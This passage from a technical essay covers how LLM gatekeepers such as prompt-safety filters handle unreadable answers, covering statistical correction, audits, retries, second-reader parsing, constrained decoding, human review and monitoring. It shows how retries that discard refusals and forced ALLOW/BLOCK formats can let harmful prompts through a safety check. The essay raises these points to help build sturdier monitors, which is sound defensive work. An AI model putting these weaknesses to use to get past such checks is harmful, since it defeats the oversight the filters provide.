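Suppose an operator assigns items to two such prompts at random, and people then score the merit of every item that got a readable answer. The scores average 65.0 under the prompt that fails on 61% of items and 60.8 under the one that fails on 8%. Random assignment makes the two groups equally good on average, so the gap must come from which answers were readable. Under the normal distribution, items with readable answers score an average of 0.99c above the average for all items with the first prompt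 and 0.15c above it with the second, where c measures how strongly the hidden factors are linked. Solving the two equations gives c = 5 and an average of 60 for all items.

The prompt qualifies only because people score the items. If the model scored them, a change of wording could change the scores too. Without a variable that qualifies, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which can hardly be checked against the data.

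### Matching the method to the data

| What the operator has | Suitable method | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of accepted items only | Bounds | Nothing about the missing labels |
| Labels for readable items, and detailed records of every item | Doubly robust estimation | Labels are missing at random given the records, and every kind of item is sometimes readable |
| Stored rejected items, and people to read about a hundred of them | Random audit with weights | The readers judge correctly |
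| A second model that judges every rejected item, and human labels from each group | Sensitivity-specificity correction | The model's error rates within a group are the same in both samples |
| Merit scores for readable items, and prompts or parsers assigned at random | Heckman's model | The hidden factors are jointly normal |

When people can judge an item by reading it, as with a blocked prompt or a dropped web page, the audit needs weaker assumptions than any other method that gives a single figure. It can't show how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. To estimate outcomes like that, the operator could let through a random quarter of the items for which the gatekeeper's answer was unreadable, and count each result four times.

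## Designs that keep an unreadable answer apart from a rejection

An operator can audit unreadable answers, or let a random share of those items through, only if the gatekeeper records them separately from rejections. That takes a third outcome, "no verdict", alongside accept and reject. In outline:

```
function check(item):
    for attempt in 1 to 3:
        answer = ask_model(item)          # text, or an error code
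        outcome, cause = parse(answer)    # ACCEPT, REJECT or NO_VERDICT
        save(item, attempt, answer, outcome, cause, versions)
        if outcome is ACCEPT or REJECT:
            return outcome
        if cause is "refused" or "abstained":
            return NO_VERDICT             # asking again could bias the result
    return NO_VERDICT

outcome = check(item)
if outcome is ACCEPT:      let_through(item)
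if outcome is REJECT:      reject(item)
if outcome is NO_VERDICT:  hold(item) and add_to_review_queue(item)
```

The gatekeeper saves every attempt, with the raw answer and the versions of the model, prompt and parser. If it can't read an answer, it also records the cause, which might be a code fence, a token limit, a provider's filter, a timeout or a refusal. It records a deliberate abstention, such as PolicyGuard's REVIEW, as a separate cause.

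Holding an item until someone reviews it is as safe as failing closed, because the item does not get through in the meantime. If an AI agent requests to delete files and the check returns an unreadable answer, the files stay where they are. The sender can also get a more accurate message. PolicyGuard could show a programmer a message that it failed to check a prompt, and a recruiter's system could request the file again from an applicant. These messages would bring back some of the complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder's argument depends on.

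The third outcome is useful only if later steps keep it separate from a rejection. The software in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels a judgement "unknown" when the call fails or the answer doesn't parse. It then gives that judgement a score of 0, the same as a safety failure.

A well-chosen answer format leaves fewer items without a verdict. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which compares four formats, models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included the requested JSON somewhere in the answer, but only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else. A parser that looks for a JSON object inside the answer will therefore lose fewer verdicts than one that requires the whole answer to be JSON.

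### Retries

Asking the model again is the cheapest repair, but it works only on items that sometimes succeed. Suppose 15% of a group's inputs always produce an unreadable answer, another 10% do so half the time, and the rest never do. On the first try, 15% + 5% = 20% fail. After three tries, the share without a verdict is

15% + 10% × 0.5³ = 16.25%.

If every input had the same 20% chance of failing each time, only 0.8% would remain after three tries. The difference can show up in the log. In this case the second try succeeds on 12.5% of the items that reach it and the third on only 7.1%, because items that keep failing make up a growing share of what is left.

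Real failures can cluster like this. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, trained a small model to translate English sentences into a formal notation with strict rules. With only 600 training examples, 55% of the model's outputs were invalid. After eight tries, 10.2% of the sentences still had no valid output, 13 times as many as if the failures had been independent. The share was 18.9% among the longest quarter of sentences and 6.2% among the shortest quarter.

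Zhang simply sampled again, but a retry that tells the model what went wrong may do better. In Verma's study, which sent back the error message, 451 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 failed first attempts eventually led to a valid answer. However, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages across all models left out a deeper fault because a code fence hid it. Verma proposes removing the fence before writing the message, but has not tested this. The system in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) also adds a hint written for each type of error. After three failed attempts, it records a parsing failure.

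Retrying until an answer parses can also change the final verdict. Suppose that, for a harmful prompt, a model returns a readable acceptance 20% of the time, a readable rejection 10% of the time, and a refusal with no verdict 70% of the time. With one call, the prompt has a 20% chance of getting through. With up to three calls, the chance is 20% × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²), or about 44%. The retries discard the refusals, which were a sign that something was wrong, so the outline above stops after a refusal. Timeouts are safer to retry, provided they are unrelated to the item.

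### A second reader

If the parser misses a verdict in the model's answer, another program can search the answer for it. The largest test of this idea comes from MedVision, a benchmark in which models locate structures in medical images and measure tumours, angles and distances. A fixed text pattern accepted only answers that appeared between two particular tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes how a second language model, Gemma 4 31B, reread the responses of 18 models.

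| Task | Responses | Rejected by the pattern | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

"Success" here evidently means that the software found an answer, whether or not the measurement was right, since each "before" figure equals the share of responses the pattern accepted. The second reader recovered between 55% and 76% of the rejected responses. The gains were very uneven. Llama 3.2 11B's success rate on tumours rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its apparent failures were formatting problems.

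MedVision's second reader never sees the image or the correct answer, and it can't change an answer that the pattern already found. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer. Ordinary code then finds that sentence in the original response and copies the digits from it, so the second reader can't add an invented number to the results. The software records whether the answer was in the expected format, in another format, absent, or undetermined because the second reader failed. The last outcome applies to about 0.4% of responses.

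Even with these checks, the second reader can still quote the wrong sentence, such as an early estimate that the model later corrected. The risk is greater in a gatekeeper, because the model's answer may quote the item. If an applicant's letter contains the words "Decision: accept" and the model repeats them, a second reader could take them for the verdict, and the quotation would pass the check. MedVision measures how often the second reader agrees with the pattern on responses that both can read, a useful test but one limited to well-formatted responses. Its output also varies between runs on identical hardware, so the stored answers have to serve as the record.

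Simple code can make a worse mistake and read a verdict as its opposite. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a parser searched each verdict for CORRECT before it searched for INCORRECT. INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so the parser read every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers noticed because a small model appeared to have answered all 200 trivia questions correctly. A parser that searched for "acceptable" first would make the same error with "unacceptable".

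Even so, a second reader can do far less harm than the default. In the two-group example, a second reader that misread 3% of each group's 200 unreadable answers would add 6 wrong readings per group, whereas the default rejects 120 acceptable items. However, MedVision's evidence is about numerical measurements, and accept-or-reject verdicts may not be as easy to recover.

### Forcing a valid format

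Constrained decoding prevents malformed answers while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time and, at each step, gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that would break the required format, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1. After the text `{"decision": "`, for example, it might allow only tokens that begin ALLOW or BLOCK.

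Enforcing an output schema is very effective against parse failures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model that compared pairs of answers gave an unreadable verdict about 24% of the time when it answered in plain text. With an enforced schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every model and test. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that five small models followed the schema 79% to 100% of the time without enforcement and 100% of the time with it.

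A request can still fail in two ways: a provider's filter can block it, or a token limit can cut the answer off. When Zhang set a tight length limit, ordinary constrained decoding left 74 of 1,132 outputs unfinished. A variant that always kept a way to finish within the limit completed all of them.

#### The effect on accuracy

Recent studies disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, found that asking for JSON on school mathematics lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised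 it, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that such losses come mostly from unfair comparisons. Across eleven models, they found that constrained decoding did at least as well as free writing when the prompt and the expected format were the same. They also prove that it can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the format permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays fixed. The chance changes from P to P / Z, where Z is at most 1 and is found by multiplying together the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens at each step of the correct answer.

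Suppose a model decides its answer at a single token, giving the right verdict 60% of the time, the wrong one 20% of the time and a garbled answer the other 20%. Then Z, the total probability of the two valid verdicts, is 0.8. Constrained decoding raises the share of right verdicts from 60% to 75%, but it also raises the share of wrong ones from 20% to 25%.

The disagreement is therefore partly about scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, while *The Format Tax* searches malformed answers for the result and gives credit if it finds it. The proof also doesn't apply when the constraint covers the reasoning, as when a model has to reason inside a JSON field. One model lost 25 points, so operators should test their own models.

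#### Silent errors

In a gatekeeper, constrained decoding can replace a failure the operator would see with a wrong verdict that looks normal. Suppose the model would begin a refusal with probability 92%, write ALLOW with 5% and write BLOCK with 3%. If the format permits only ALLOW and BLOCK, the software rescales their probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the item probably gets through and appears in the log as an ordinary acceptance.

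Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this in three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers the software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong answers | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The enforced format removed every visible failure but produced no more usable correct answers. In a separate test with 200 calendar requests, one of the models returned valid JSON every time with either method, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the format. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as a valid entry for 180 minutes when the request was for a 30-minute meeting.

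In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) studied models that choose one of ten tools for a request, or none if no tool fits. Constrained decoding turned 698 wrong answers into correct decisions to use none. In 545 of those cases, the earlier answer had contained no readable choice, and in no case had the model made the right decision in a form that the scoring rule rejected. Compared with free writing, the constraint made models better at picking a tool when they needed one. But it made them worse at declining in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. If constrained decoding shifted a gatekeeper's model towards accepting in the same way, more bad items would get through.

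Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form avoids much of the loss in accuracy. *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of school mathematics problems when it answered directly in valid JSON and 39.0% when it wrote a free draft first. The model can still make mistakes when it fills in the form, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes cases in which the final field did not match the answer in the text above it.

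A gatekeeper's second step should also be able to return "no verdict", so that it doesn't turn a draft that is only a refusal into ALLOW or BLOCK. This is a proposal, and models may overuse such an option, as they did in Ling and colleagues' tests.

### Referral to a person

In the two-group example, sending every item with no verdict to a person means reading 400 of 11,000 items. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work. Half of that time goes to items from group B, which sends only 9% of the total.

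If the reviewers can't keep up, the system may again reject items by default. Suppose they have time for 250 items and the system rejects whatever is still waiting after a week. It then rejects 150 items unread, about 90 of them acceptable. If the backlog is split evenly, each group loses 45 acceptable items, 7.5% of group B's total and 0.75% of group A's. Taking items from the queue at random, rather than in order of arrival, would at least make the 250 a fair sample of the rest.

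Reviewers may also treat a referral as a warning sign, a risk that Sargeant and colleagues raise for loan officers who see a flagged prediction. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 30% of the acceptable items referred to them, but would reject only 10% if they didn't know the items had been referred. Including the model's own errors, the system then wrongly rejects 14% of group B's acceptable items and 10.4% of group A's. If reviewers wrongly rejected only 10%, the system's rate of wrongful rejection would be the same for both groups.

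Both calculations are hypothetical. One possible safeguard is to label these items "not yet checked" and mix them with randomly chosen items that the gatekeeper accepted or rejected normally. Reviewers then can't tell why they were given an item, and their reviews of the extra items also audit the gatekeeper's normal decisions.

For literature screening, Madeyski and colleagues recommend referral. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) describes a similarly lenient system, whose model answers yes, no or maybe about each relevant passage. A "no" lowers the passage's weight or marks it as uncertain, but doesn't exclude the paper. In a test on 16 papers, the system included 8, while two simpler systems included 4 and 2. All 16 belonged in the review, so the test can't show how much extra reading the leniency would cause.

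### Monitoring and paired tests

An alarm on the overall rate of unreadable answers catches sudden breakdowns. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses a similar check, aborting a repeat run if more than 1% of its answers fail to parse. But an overall rate can hide failures in a small group, so an operator also needs separate rates for each language, file format and range of lengths, and for each version of the model, prompt and parser. Rates for small groups will be rough. If 10 of 50 answers are unreadable, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

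Recalculating the results under different rules for unreadable answers also helps, because it shows readers which results depend on the rule. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest of seven models gave unreadable verdicts 23% of the time. The researchers calculated each model's error rate with unreadable verdicts counted as positive, counted as negative and left out. The choice moved the rate by less than 2 percentage points for five models and by at most 6.1 for the other two.

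A single random audit of rejected items goes out of date when the provider updates the model or the mix of items changes. A standing audit would draw a few items every week from the rejections and the unreadable answers, and weight them as in the earlier examples. The statistical method is well established, but using it routinely in gatekeepers is still a proposal.

Paired tests can find a problem before it affects anyone. The tester takes one item, changes only its format or language, and runs both versions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers free software for this that adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, rewords a text, or changes its length. In trials with four models that grade text, the models did worst on most benchmarks when only the layout had changed, although many of the tests used just ten samples. These tests compare scores, so a gatekeeper's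 operator would also have to count missing verdicts.

*BabelJudge* (2026) applies the same alterations, such as shuffling sentences or removing capitalised words, to texts in several languages. These alterations don't carry over to every language. Removing capitalised words would do almost nothing to a Korean text, because Korean has no capital letters.

Lee ran a paired test that resembles a real gatekeeper more closely, because it changed only the user's request from English to Korean and kept the instructions in English. The table shows the percentage of answers with no readable choice when the models wrote freely. With "raw text", the model continues the prompt. Deployed systems normally use the chat format.

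| Model | Raw text, English | Raw text, Korean | Chat format, English | Chat format, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.5 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.0 | 31.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2 | 18.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Korean requests led to many more unreadable answers in all three models when the prompts were raw text, but the gap disappeared in the chat format. A paired test therefore has to use the same prompt format, model and parser as the gatekeeper.

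To analyse such a test, the operator counts the pairs in which only one version fails. If 30 of 300 items are unreadable only in Korean and 6 only in English, the difference is 24 in 300, or 8 percentage points. Items that fail in both languages don't affect this difference. The translations need checking too. Lee discarded a first set of machine translations, in which some questions had become statements and some tool names had been spelled out in Korean letters. Lee had a native speaker review all 200 requests in the second set.
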